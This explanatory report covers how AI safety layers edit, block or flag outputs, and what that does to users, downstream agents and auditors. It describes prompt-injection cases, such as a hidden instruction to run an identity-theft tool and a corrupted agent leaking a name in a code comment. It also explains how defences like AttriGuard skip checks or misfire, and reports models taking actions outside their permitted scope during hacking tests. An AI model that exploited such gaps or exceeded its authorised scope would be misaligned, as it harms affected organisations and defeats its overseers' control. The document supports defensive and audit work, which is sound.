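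The wording of a label can affect belief even when the label makes no claim about truth. In one experiment in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, the label "AI-Generated" lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, while "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. Readers evidently treated a note about how a picture was made as a reason to doubt the post. If a safety layer marks a sentence "edited by a safety check", users might likewise doubt the sentence even when the edit corrected it.

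### A missing label can look like approval

Labelling some false items can make the unlabelled ones more believable. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, first tested this on 5,271 people, who rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some saw no labels, and others saw a tag reading "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered the perceived accuracy of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187, while untagged false headlines rose to 0.229. Both effects were small, perhaps because many people missed the tag. When the researchers asked some participants about the untagged headlines, 21.5% said fact-checkers had verified them.

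In the second experiment, 1,568 people each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. In one group, 12 of the false headlines carried a large red "FALSE" stamp.

| Headline | Would consider sharing, no stamps used | Would consider sharing, some false headlines stamped |
|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

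People had good reason to trust unstamped headlines more, because 16 of those 20 were true, compared with 16 of all 32. But the same reasoning also led people to put more trust in the four unstamped headlines that were false.

The stamps still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall, because they covered three-quarters of them. With lower coverage, the result could reverse. Suppose the percentages in the table stay the same however many headlines a platform stamps. Out of 100 false headlines, an average person would then consider sharing these numbers:

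| False headlines stamped | Stamped ones shared | Unstamped ones shared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29.8 | 29.8 |
| 75 | 12.1 | 9.1 | 21.1 |
| 50 | 8.1 | 18.1 | 26.2 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 29.0 | 32.2 |

The break-even point is about 32. A platform that caught fewer would increase the sharing of false headlines by labelling some of them. The real break-even point is probably lower, because people who know that a platform checks very little should read less into a missing stamp. But users rarely know how much a platform checks.

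An AI assistant's users have the same difficulty. Let *w* be the share of its answers that are wrong and *k* the share of those wrong answers that a safety layer labels. If the layer never labels a correct answer, the share of unlabelled answers that are wrong is

*w*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *wk*).

Suppose 10 answers in 100 are wrong and the layer labels two of them. Eight of the 98 unlabelled answers (8.2%) are still wrong, so a missing label should make the user only slightly more confident. A user who assumes that the layer catches every error will accept all eight. If the layer labelled nine of the ten, only 1.1% of the unlabelled answers would be wrong, and that assumption would do much less harm.

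In a third group, Pennycook and colleagues also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, which made it clear that nobody had checked the unstamped ones. The implied truth effect disappeared and slightly reversed. A safety layer can't easily label answers "TRUE", because an answer that passes a filter for dangerous content may still be false. It could instead tell users what it checks, for example that it compares doses with official guidance but does not look for drug interactions.

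### Community Notes often arrive too late

Community Notes lets volunteers on X, formerly Twitter, write corrections to misleading posts. X shows a note beneath the post once enough volunteers who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. In X's own pilot tests, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the misleading post, according to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026). But an analysis after the full launch found no significant fall in engagement, probably because the notes appeared too late.

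These results are compatible because the pilot measured the effect on people who saw a note, while the later analysis measured total engagement, most of which may come before a note appears. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a study of more than 2.2 million posts in which notes took an average of 24.29 hours to appear. Ordinary users had posted a debunking reply to 99.3% of the misleading posts within two hours.

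The same review reports that users delete their own posts more often when the posts have notes, and that notes reduce reposts. It also cites an estimate that misleading posts with notes get 36.85% fewer reposts than posts that aren't misleading. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the note, because the two kinds of post differ in other ways.

Users don't seem to become more careful after being corrected. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tracked accounts before and after their first correction and compared them with uncorrected accounts. Corrected accounts got fewer replies in the following week, but the researchers detected no fall in misleading posts.

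AI systems can avoid most of this delay because they can annotate an answer in a fraction of a second, although asynchronous filters add some of it back.

### Visible corrections inform readers and cost some trust

A news organisation that retracts a story admits a fault in its own product, as an AI provider does when it discloses that it has corrected an answer. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of retractions on 2,862 Americans. Everyone saw a mock Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a Canadian had become an executioner for Islamic State, a story similar to one the real CBC had retracted. Participants then saw no correction, a retraction by the CBC, a message from someone else questioning the story, or both messages. The researchers measured accuracy and trust on four-point scales.

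| What participants saw | Change in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction by the CBC | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Someone else questions the story | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, CBC first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, CBC second | +0.57 | −0.14 |

The retraction cut the share of people who thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate to 19.0%, from 63.3% without any correction. It also reduced trust slightly, but relative to the normal spread of answers, the gain in accuracy was more than seven times as large as the loss of trust.

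However, the results gave the CBC's managers a reason to stay quiet. Trust fell less when an outsider questioned the story than when the CBC retracted it, and admitting the error first did not protect the CBC from a later challenge. This seems to conflict with the research on disclosing AI use, in which trust fell further when someone else revealed that AI had been used. But the outsider in this experiment only questioned the story's source. Nobody accused the CBC of knowingly hiding the error, whereas a silent edit, if discovered, would look like deliberate concealment.

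Corrections can also hurt organisations that made no mistake. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile. Reading fact-checks of political claims made people's beliefs more accurate, but it also made them trust the news less and see the media as more biased. The effect was greatest when the fact-check contradicted a claim that suited the reader's politics.

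A provider that discloses its corrections should therefore expect to lose a little trust. Some of that loss is justified, because a reader who learns that the CBC published a false story, or a user who learns that a model got a dose wrong, has reason to trust the source slightly less.

### Scientific journals also make silent changes

Journals normally publish a notice when they correct a paper, because other researchers may already have relied on the original. A *stealth correction* changes the published paper without a notice. Retraction Watch's *Stealth corrections* (2024) describes a case involving René Aquarius, a neuroscience researcher. He found identical images that supposedly showed different groups of animals and reported them on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers. The journal replaced the material without a notice and added a formal correction only after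 he complained.

Aquarius told Retraction Watch that silent changes take away a key means for readers to be critical, "namely that you know what has happened". He and his colleagues collected 131 cases from several publishers for *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (2024). The count doesn't measure how common the practice is, because a stealth correction is found only when someone kept or remembers the old version. The researchers want publishers to document every change and scientists to keep a public register of the silent ones they find.

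Many of these corrections presumably made the papers more accurate, but they still did harm because anyone who had cited the earlier version had no way of knowing it had changed. Readers also couldn't see that the paper had once contained duplicated images, which might have led them to examine the rest of the data more carefully. Silently correcting an AI's answer similarly hides an error that might have led users to check the model's other answers.

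### Europe requires platforms to give reasons

Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), a *hosting service* that restricts something because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms must give the affected user a clear and specific *statement of reasons*. Hosting services store information that users provide, and they include social networks and online marketplaces. The duty covers removed posts, demotion, suspended payments and closed accounts, so it generally forbids shadowbanning. The exceptions include deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam.

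The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it and any use of automation. It must also identify the law or term the user broke and explain how to challenge the decision. A separate article requires online platforms, except small companies, to send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission.

The database shows that a company can give reasons on a huge scale without revealing much. Earlier research described in *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that social media platforms formally complied but left out many useful details that the database makes optional. Their entries also differed significantly from their transparency reports. In one example from *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports but recorded no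 fully automated actions in the database.

Vague entries may be partly the fault of the database's categories, not only of the companies. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) compared the categories with the rules that platforms publish and found that they fit poorly. Some categories overlap, so a moderator may have several reasonable choices or fall back on a catch-all. The researchers used a language model to match rules to categories. It agreed only modestly with their one human annotator, so they treat most of these patterns as suggestive.

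Outsiders also can't check whether individual decisions were right. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which analyzes the database's 35 fields, notes that published statements must exclude personal data. The database doesn't include the posts, so a researcher can count the removals for hate speech but can't judge whether a particular post was hateful. The post's author can judge this because they have both the post and the statement.

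### An assistant's user never had the original

Article 17 does not obviously cover an answer that an AI assistant generates, because the user did not supply it. Objections based on free expression are also weaker when a provider edits its own model's answer than when a platform removes someone's post, because the edit silences nobody and the person with most at stake is the reader.

For that reason, the experiments on readers apply to assistants more directly than the studies of authors do. Someone who sees a label on one AI answer and none on the next is in much the same position as Pennycook and colleagues' participants. The research on explained removals applies better to refusals, where the system rejects something the user has written and an explanation might help the user rephrase an innocent request or disguise a harmful one.

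Silent edits are also harder to detect in an assistant's output than in a user's own post. Someone whose post is hidden knows what it said and can look for it from a second account, but an assistant's user has never seen the raw output. Asking the assistant again from another account proves little, because a model often words its answers differently each time. Reddit's users could compare Huffman's version with what they remembered writing, and Aquarius could compare two versions of a paper. Usually only the provider could compare the raw and edited versions of a private AI answer, and only if it had kept both.

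A better argument for silent edits comes from journalism. Newspapers don't list the mistakes that editors fix before printing, and few readers would want them to. A provider could say that changing 12 tablets to 8 before delivery is ordinary editing, and that users should judge the finished answer. This is reasonable for someone who only uses the finished product. But developers also run the same model in other products without the same checks, whereas newspaper readers don't use a reporter's first drafts elsewhere. Newspaper editing is also meant to improve the story. An editor who removed the important facts and presented the rest as the paper's best work would mislead readers, even if every remaining sentence was true.

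## What does an AI agent do after its output is edited, blocked or flagged?

An AI agent, unlike an assistant's user, can usually see its raw output. When a safety layer changes or blocks one of the agent's actions, its next step depends on the information it has about the intervention. It may find a safer way to finish the task, give up, or continue as though its original action had gone through.

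### Four places to intervene

An agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a database query, software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. At each turn, the software gives the model a record of the task so far, called its *context*, which serves as the agent's memory.

Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, describe a safety layer built at Oracle that can step in at several points in this loop.

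| Point | Example | Effect of a block |
|---|---|---|
| Message | A user's request, or the agent's reply | The recipient doesn't get it |
| Tool call | An instruction to send an email | The action doesn't happen |
| Tool result | A web page that the agent fetched | The agent doesn't learn what the page contained |
| Hand-off | Figures that one agent passes to another | The second agent works without them |

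MAS-Guard can allow a step, block it, give the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, or pause until the user approves. If several checks disagree, the strictest decision applies. With an outside company's agent, MAS-Guard may see only the messages the agent sends and receives.

In one test, a request to summarise advances in quantum computing also contained an instruction to run an identity-theft tool. The safety layer MAS-Guard blocked the whole request, so the agent did nothing. Another safety layer, ToolSafe, blocked only the call to the theft tool, but by then the malicious plan had replaced the original one, and the agent never returned to the research. A third method marked the request as untrusted, and the agent completed one of the two research steps. All three methods got a perfect security score, though the agent completed useful work only under the third.

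### After a block, the agent chooses again

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tracked what agents eventually did after being blocked. They studied defences against *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, file or other content that an agent will read. These attacks are hard to distinguish from normal work. An agent asked to pay Alice may have to look up her account number, so outside text legitimately affects the payment, but the same kind of text could also tell the agent to pay someone else.

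AttriGuard is a defence that works out what an agent would do if outside text had less influence over it. If the agent's proposed action matches that exactly, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, it may be reviewed further.

The researchers made three versions of each of 14 tasks, one with no added text, one with text that agreed with the user, and one with text that conflicted with the user. They ran each version five times with AttriGuard and five times without it, for 420 runs. Each row below covers 70 runs.

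| Added text | AttriGuard | Unauthorised outcome | Authorised outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 0 | 41 |
| None | On | 0 | 35 |
| Agrees with the user | Off | 0 | 60 |
| Agrees with the user | On | 0 | 52 |
| Conflicts with the user | Off | 17 | 38 |
| Conflicts with the user | On | 2 | 47 |

AttriGuard clearly reduced the unauthorised outcomes, but its effect on the authorised ones is uncertain. With only 14 tasks, the rise from 38 to 47 and the smaller falls in the runs without an attack could both be due to chance.

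In the runs with conflicting text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised actions, and in 12 of those cases the agent went on to do what the user had asked. It also blocked nine actions that the user had authorised, and the user did not get the intended outcome in any of those cases. Ahad and colleagues therefore call a block "a state transition, not the final outcome". After a block, the agent has to choose its next action with the failed attempt in its context.

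The difference is probably because an agent stopped from following an attacker can still return to the user's request, while an agent stopped from doing the right thing has already tried its best option. These counts show what can happen, but there are too few cases to estimate how often.

In a separate test, AttriGuard wrongly blocked 113 of 240 authorised actions, and it blocked 87 of 240 unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, but AttriGuard showed no sign of blocking unauthorised actions more often. Its review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but more of them skipped the review because they matched the reference exactly.

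Some layers also change the agent's context. When a defence called AgentWatcher flags an action, the software cancels it and deletes earlier tool results from the context, so the agent has to continue without them. In a test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher cut successful attacks from 16% to 0% but also cut completed tasks from 60% to 28%. The deletions may explain only part of that loss, because AgentWatcher also flags legitimate actions. In one test, it flagged all 24 authorised actions and all 24 unauthorised ones when outside text conflicted with the user's request.

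A block can disable the next safety check. The version of AttriGuard that the researchers tested skipped its check on a batch of tool calls if it had answered the previous batch with only empty results. As a result, 18 of 168 consequential actions went unchecked, and two of those produced the unauthorised outcome. That outcome occurred in only two defended runs, so the skipped check accounts for at least one of them and perhaps both. The researchers fixed the fault with a small patch. The fault never appeared when any result in the batch had content, so returning a short notice instead of an empty result would probably have avoided it.

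### Placeholders, reminders and rewritten content

A layer that finds suspicious text in a tool result can replace it with a placeholder, rewrite it, or deliver it with a warning. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested all three on agents that type commands into a computer, using five models and a set of tasks on which attacks often succeeded. Another language model judged the results.

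| What the agent receives | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| The original text | 58.2% |
| A `BLOCKED_INPUT` placeholder instead of any text that a classifier flags | About 44% |
| A paraphrase meant to remove instructions | About 42% |
| The original between labels, with a warning not to follow instructions in it | About 26% |
| The original with a reminder after every result, plus a stricter opening prompt | 14.3% |

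The layer inserted a placeholder only when its classifier caught an attack, and any attack it missed reached the agent unchanged, so the placeholder's poor performance doesn't mean that agents ignore placeholders. The reminders needed no detection because they followed every result.

Paraphrasing made attacks slightly more successful for two of the five models. The researchers had told the rewriting model to remove commands but keep code and file paths unchanged, so a harmful command inside a code block could have survived.

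Reminders raised completion of the agents' real tasks by 42.4 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but lowered it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B. These comparisons are rough because the researchers did not run every model on the same tasks with every defence.

Kachuee and colleagues got a very different result for reminders. Their attacks included planted instructions, corrupted agents and attempts to extract private data. These are the scores for agents running on GPT-5.6 Terra:

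| Defence | Successful attacks | Task score without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 50.0% |
| Reminders of the original task | 26.3% | 50.1% |
| Filtering or rewriting messages to keep what is relevant | 27.8% | 47.2% |
| Labels around untrusted text | 9.0% | 45.1% |
| Blocking unsafe tool calls (ToolSafe) | 10.6% | 40.5% |
| MAS-Guard | 4.8% | 48.4% |

Reminders cut successful attacks from 24.0% to 14.9% on one of the six sets of tests but did almost nothing on some of the others. Nguyen and colleagues also rewrote the opening prompt, and they used different models and attacks. A reminder works only if the model follows it, so developers would need to test it on their own agent.

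In one case, a corrupted agent tried to expose a person's name by adding the comment "Copyright: John Doe" to some code. One defence rewrote the message to contain only code, but the name got through because the comment was part of the code. MAS-Guard blocked messages containing the name until the agents produced a version without it, so the attack failed and the task succeeded.

Kachuee and colleagues measured task scores only when there was no attack, so those scores don't show how often agents recover after a justified block. Nguyen and colleagues measured task completion during attacks. In one experiment, a layer replaced forbidden commands with a fixed placeholder command. Task completion fell from 71.5% to 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 54.0% to 17.0% for GPT-4o-mini, with no clear improvement in security. The researchers had adapted this layer from a system designed for structured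 tool calls, so the original system may do better.

Blocking a message between agents can also make a task fail without stopping the agents. In one of Kachuee and colleagues' tests, a user asked the agents to email a list of departments to an internal audit address. AgentDoG-1.5, another safety layer, allowed the database query but blocked the message containing its results. The emailing agent then sent an email saying that the data was unavailable. A program that checked only whether an email was sent would have counted the task as a success.

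### One changed query and 200 missing reminders

Suppose a group of clinics uses two agents to remind patients about overdue check-ups. A planning agent writes a database query, and a second agent runs it and emails everyone on the resulting list. The planner writes:

`SELECT email FROM patients WHERE last_visit < '2025-01-01'`

The query matches 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are children. The clinics don't allow agents to email children, so the safety layer adds `AND age >= 18` without telling either agent. The second agent emails the 800 adults and reports that it has finished.

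The planner's context still contains the query it wrote. Its next job is to record who received a reminder, so it reuses the same condition:

`UPDATE patients SET reminded = TRUE WHERE last_visit < '2025-01-01'`

The layer enforces the rule correctly and allows the planner's command because it doesn't email anyone. But the database now falsely shows that all 1,000 patients got a reminder, so the staff who would have phoned the children's parents see no reason to call.

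With a *disclosed edit*, the safety layer would return the changed query to the planner with a note about the new condition. The planner could then use that condition in both commands.

With a *coded refusal*, the layer would reject the query and return a code meaning that the list included children. The second agent would have to recognise the code, stop, and pass it back to the planner, which could try again with an age limit. If the second agent mistook the refusal for an empty list, it would email nobody and report that it had finished. The planner would then mark all 1,000 patients as reminded.

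With a *flag*, the original query would run and return results with a marker on each child's record. The email program would have to read the markers before sending anything, skip those patients, and report to the planner which ones it had skipped.

| Intervention | Emails sent | Patients marked as reminded | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent edit | 800 | 1,000 | The records are wrong for 200 children |
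| Disclosed edit that the planner uses | 800 | 800 | Nothing |
| Refusal that reaches the planner | 800 | 800 | The task takes an extra attempt |
| Refusal mistaken for an empty list | 0 | 1,000 | The records are wrong for everyone |
| Flag that both agents use | 800 | 800 | Nothing |
| Flag that both agents ignore | 1,000 | 1,000 | 200 children get emails |

A silent edit works with software that can't handle codes or flags, and in that software it does less damage than a badly handled refusal. But developers can fix how a program handles refusals, while no improvement to the program would reveal an edit that the safety layer hides from it.

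Ordinary tests could easily miss this kind of error. Ahad and colleagues paused recorded agent runs just before a consequential action, had a model write that action again, then replayed the remaining steps unchanged. In 50 of 78 cases, the new action usually failed to reproduce the original's immediate effect, but 23 of those 50 cases passed the final test of task success. In 22 of the 23, the model had called the right tool, so checking the tool's name would not have revealed the problem either. A model rather than a safety layer made these changes, but the later steps continued from the original action, as the planner does.

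### Continuing a conversation after a refusal

A refusal stays in the agent's context unless the developer removes it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers that after a classifier stops Claude, they must remove or reword the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the whole conversation. If they leave the context unchanged, the refusals will continue.

Clearing an agent's whole context after a refusal is risky in the middle of a long task, because the agent loses the record of what it has already done and may do it again. Removing only the refused turn keeps that record, but the agent may propose the same thing later because its context no longer shows the refusal. A developer can avoid both problems by replacing the turn with a short note that a step was refused, without repeating the text that triggered the classifier.

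Other signals besides status code 200 can make a refusal look like a success. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a session goes idle after a refusal. One of its status fields may contain `end_turn`, the usual value for a normal finish, so the program has to check a second field as well. In a batch of requests, Anthropic lists a refused request as "succeeded".

A fallback model can continue without a reset, but it receives only part of the first model's work. If Claude stops partway through a streamed answer, Anthropic gives the fallback model the text written so far but not the tool calls, so the fallback model might repeat a search that Claude already ran. If the answer was not streamed, the fallback model gets none of it.

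When a model refuses and a fallback model takes over, the fallback model can't read the first model's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*. Claude often works through a problem before it answers, and the API returns this reasoning to the developer as an encrypted *thinking block*. If the first model had worked out a plan but not yet written it in its answer, the fallback model has to work it out again.

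When developers send an interrupted answer back on the next turn, Anthropic instructs them to keep the text and the marker showing where the models changed, but drop the first model's thinking and any tool calls it left for their program to run. A refusal may follow a tool call, so the program should wait for the whole response before running any tool calls in it.

In the Claude apps, Anthropic warns that switching back to a Fable model can trigger another fallback if the original request is still in the conversation. Researchers testing an agent need to know when a switch happened, because the score then reflects the work of both models. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, records which model produced each response, according to the institute's guide *Fallbacks*.

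### Editing the agent's own memory

In the clinic example, the planner's context contained its original query but no record of the layer's edit. The layer could instead replace the original with the edited query. The planner would then probably use the same age limit when updating the database, because the limit would be in a query it seemed to have written. The records would be correct, but the planner would be treating the layer's decision as its own. If a user asked why it had left out the children, it might make up a reason.

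Claude would have little to compare the edited text with, because the application sends the earlier conversation back at every turn and a changed message looks like any other. The application also sends back the thinking blocks but can't rewrite them, so the planner's earlier reasoning might still describe a query for every overdue patient, which would give it a clue that something had changed.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* also describes an automatic check for altered conversations. When an application sends back a thinking block, the API checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages have not changed since Claude produced it, and returns an error if they have. The check applies to all API accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and to newer accounts using several other models.

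Anthropic introduced this check to prevent distillation, because people could extract Claude's hidden reasoning by editing the conversation before a thinking block. Based on Anthropic's description, it would also detect a safety layer that changed an old message after Claude had reasoned from it. It would miss a layer that edited the query immediately and sent back the edited version every time, because all of Claude's later thinking would be based on the edited text.

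Developers can also choose to have the API drop the affected thinking instead of returning an error. The API can list the dropped blocks in its response, so the developer's program can detect the mismatch. But Claude then continues from the altered conversation without the reasoning that might have exposed the change. In either case, the API detects the alteration by comparing records, so the check doesn't show whether Claude itself would notice one.

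### Who reads the flag?

Ordinary software can respond to a flag by following a fixed rule. The clinics' email program, for example, could skip every record marked as a child's. A model has to interpret the flag, so an agent that reads "this list may include children" might skip any children's records, ask for advice, or decide that the warning doesn't apply.

The wording of a marker can change an automated judge's decisions. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, studied models that decide whether to block an agent's next action. The marker they examined was a tag labelled "INFORMATION" that AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents, puts around planted instructions. This tag is not a warning from a safety layer.

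Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 74.45% of safe actions when the tag appeared earlier in the run and 0.37% when it didn't. The runs with and without the tag also differed in other ways, so the researchers took 64 cases and changed only the tag's label to "UNTRUSTED_EXTERNAL_CONTENT". They asked for each decision three times and also tested a harmless change in spacing.

The more alarming label lowered Haiku's blocking rate by 8.33 percentage points, while the change in spacing lowered it by 1.56 points. Haiku still blocked every unsafe action, so the entire drop came from blocking fewer safe ones. Perhaps the new label made it clearer that the suspicious text came from outside and was not the agent's own plan. Replacing the names of tools with meaningless codes raised Haiku's blocking rate by 11.46 points.

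The new label did not change GPT-5.6 Luna's overall blocking rate. A company that tested the wording of its warnings on one model might therefore get different results after switching to another, either deliberately or through an automatic fallback.

Fixed codes avoid this problem, but developers have to translate them between systems. For example, Claude's `refusal` becomes `content_filter` in Inspect. Someone also has to decide what the program should do with a code it doesn't recognise. For the clinics' reminders, the safest response would be to send nothing, leave the patients' records unchanged, and ask a staff member.

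## Can auditors and overseers still tell what the model did?

A downstream agent needs to learn about an intervention within seconds, but an auditor may ask about it a year later, when the only evidence left is what the operator stored. With a full record, the auditor can reconstruct even a silent edit. If the operator kept only the delivered text, the auditor can't recover the original wording, even when the correction was openly marked.

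### What the record has to contain

An intervention record needs the raw output, the delivered output, the action, the reason, the classifier version, the time, and whether the user was told. The example below, with invented names and scores, records a layer silently changing the daily limit in the paracetamol answer from 12 tablets to 8.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 09:12:31 UTC |
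| Model | assistant-4, build 118 |
| Raw output | "Take one or two 500mg tablets, leave at least four hours between doses, and take no more than 12 tablets in 24 hours." |
| Delivered output | The same text, with 8 in place of 12 |
| Action | Edit: one number replaced |
| Reason | Daily limit above official guidance |
| Classifier | dose-check 3.2, score 0.97, threshold 0.80 |
| Settings | Default policy, no override in the request |
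| User told? | No |
| Calling program told? | No |

An auditor can compare the raw and edited texts to see the edit without relying on the operator's description. The classifier version lets the auditor tell a change in the model from a change in the layer. If version 3.3 catches a mistake that version 3.2 missed, the operator can run version 3.3 on old raw outputs to find out how long the model has been making that mistake.

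Operators also need to record which checks ran on the outputs they left alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but that the classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026. A log that listed only interventions would have been empty for those chats, and it would also have been empty if the classifiers had checked every chat and found nothing.

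### Who can find the error?

The table below shows who could discover that the model got the dose wrong. The app developer is whoever built the reminder app that called the model.

| What the layer did | User or app developer | Auditor with only the delivered text | Auditor with the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silently corrected the dose | No | No | Yes |
| Corrected it with a notice | They know there was an error, but not how large | Same as the user | Yes |
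| Refused to deliver the answer | They know only that the layer objected | Can count refusals | Yes |
| Delivered it with a warning | Yes, by checking the packet | Yes | Yes |
| Missed the error | Yes, by checking the packet | Yes | Yes |

If the operator discards the raw output after a silent edit, nobody can find the error, including the operator's own safety staff.

When a safety layer edits silently, the delivered text contains only the errors it missed. An auditor who reads that text is measuring the model and the layer together and can't tell how much each contributed.

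### A model can get twice as bad without changing the log

Suppose 2% of a model's outputs are harmful, and a safety layer silently rewrites 90% of those into harmless ones. The operator keeps only the delivered text. After a model update, the share of harmful outputs doubles to 4%, but the layer also improves and rewrites 95% of them. In both periods 0.2% of the delivered outputs are harmful, so an auditor can't tell from that rate that the model got worse.

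| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful raw outputs | 2,000 (2%) | 4,000 (4%) |
| Rewritten by the layer | 1,800 | 3,800 |
| Harmful outputs in the log | 200 (0.2%) | 200 (0.2%) |

If *m* is the share of raw outputs that are harmful and *d* is the share of those that the layer rewrites, the log shows

*m*(1 − *d*).

An auditor who knows only that 0.2% of final outputs are harmful can't work out how often the model produces harmful outputs before the safety layer acts. A model that is harmful 1% of the time behind a layer that catches 80% of harmful outputs would produce the same log as a model that is harmful 20% of the time behind a layer that catches 99%.

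Users are no worse off after the update as long as the layer keeps working. But if it fails for an hour, the share of harmful answers they receive rises from 0.2% to 4%, compared with 2% under the old model. The same happens if the company puts the model in a product without the layer. A manager deciding whether to do that would see a steady 0.2% in the log and conclude that the new model was as safe as the old one.

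Intervention counts are of limited help to auditors because layers also flag harmless outputs. Suppose the layer flags 1% of them. It would then intervene 2,780 times before the update (on 1,800 harmful outputs and 980 harmless ones) and 4,760 times after it, an increase of 71%. But the count would also rise to 4,740 if the model stayed the same and the operator made the classifier more sensitive, so that it flagged 3% of harmless outputs and still caught 90% of harmful ones. The counts are almost identical in the two situations, and the log of delivered text shows a harmful rate of 0.2% in both.

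An auditor can tell the two models apart by reading a random sample of raw outputs. In a sample of 2,000, the old model would produce about 40 harmful outputs, usually between 28 and 52. The new model would produce about 80, usually between 63 and 97. Random sampling works badly for rare harms, though. If one output in 100,000 explained how to make a weapon, a sample of 2,000 would have only a 2% chance of including one. For rare harms, the operator needs to keep the raw text of everything the classifier flags, as well as a random sample of the rest.

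### Old transcripts can answer new questions

Operators can't always predict what an auditor will need to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

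Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents but no others as serious.

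None of this would have been possible if Anthropic had kept only final answers, because the evidence was in the commands Claude ran while working. The first search also shows that keeping transcripts isn't enough if nobody knows which ones to search. The missing set was found because an outside organisation was going to read it.

### Did the evaluators test the model or the product?

Evaluations of new models have the same problem as logs. A test of the model alone estimates what someone who stole it could do, while a test of the product estimates what a customer can do. Readers can easily misread a score if the evaluator doesn't say whether it comes from the model or the product.

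In the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic specifies whether it ran each test on Mythos 5, which lacks the extra safeguards, or Fable 5, which has them. The distinction matters most for hacking. On tests such as writing software exploits, Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers passed those tasks to the older model. Someone who saw only the Fable 5 result could conclude that the new model was no better at hacking than the old one.

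The two names don't cover every version of the model. For its biology and chemistry red-teaming, in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, Anthropic used an earlier "helpful-only" version with its harmlessness safeguards removed. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Anthropic expected this version to have broadly similar dangerous abilities to the final Mythos 5, but did not compare the two directly.

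| Version tested | What the result estimates |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse |
| Final model without the safety layer | What a trusted partner or a thief could get from it |
| Final model with the safety layer and fallback | What an ordinary customer gets |

Labels can also be wrong. When Anthropic first published the card, it labeled the figures for three benchmarks (FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench) "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It corrected the labels two days later.

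The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has had trouble testing models both with and without their safeguards. In its hacking tests of Mythos 5, the model took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI ran these tests with Fable's hacking safeguards switched off. The results are evidence about how the model behaves, but nobody can infer from them how often Fable 5 would do the same, because its classifiers might have stopped the task at the start. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test whether the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked, so the public had to take OpenAI's word that they did.

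A company may also use a model in several settings with different safeguards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release misses problems that arise during training or internal use. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, notes that the risk can depend on whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. A test of the released product would have missed the contractor chats, for example.

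### Hidden limits would distort outside benchmarks

Most outside testers pay for access like any other customer, so they test the model with whatever limits the provider applies. If the provider discloses a fallback, testers can account for it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, about a fifth of Fable 5's attempts switched to Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5. If Fable 5 did as well as Mythos 5 on the attempts that didn't switch, the attempts that did switch succeeded about 70% of the time. That estimate assumes the two groups of tasks were equally hard, which a tester can check by looking at which tasks triggered the switch.

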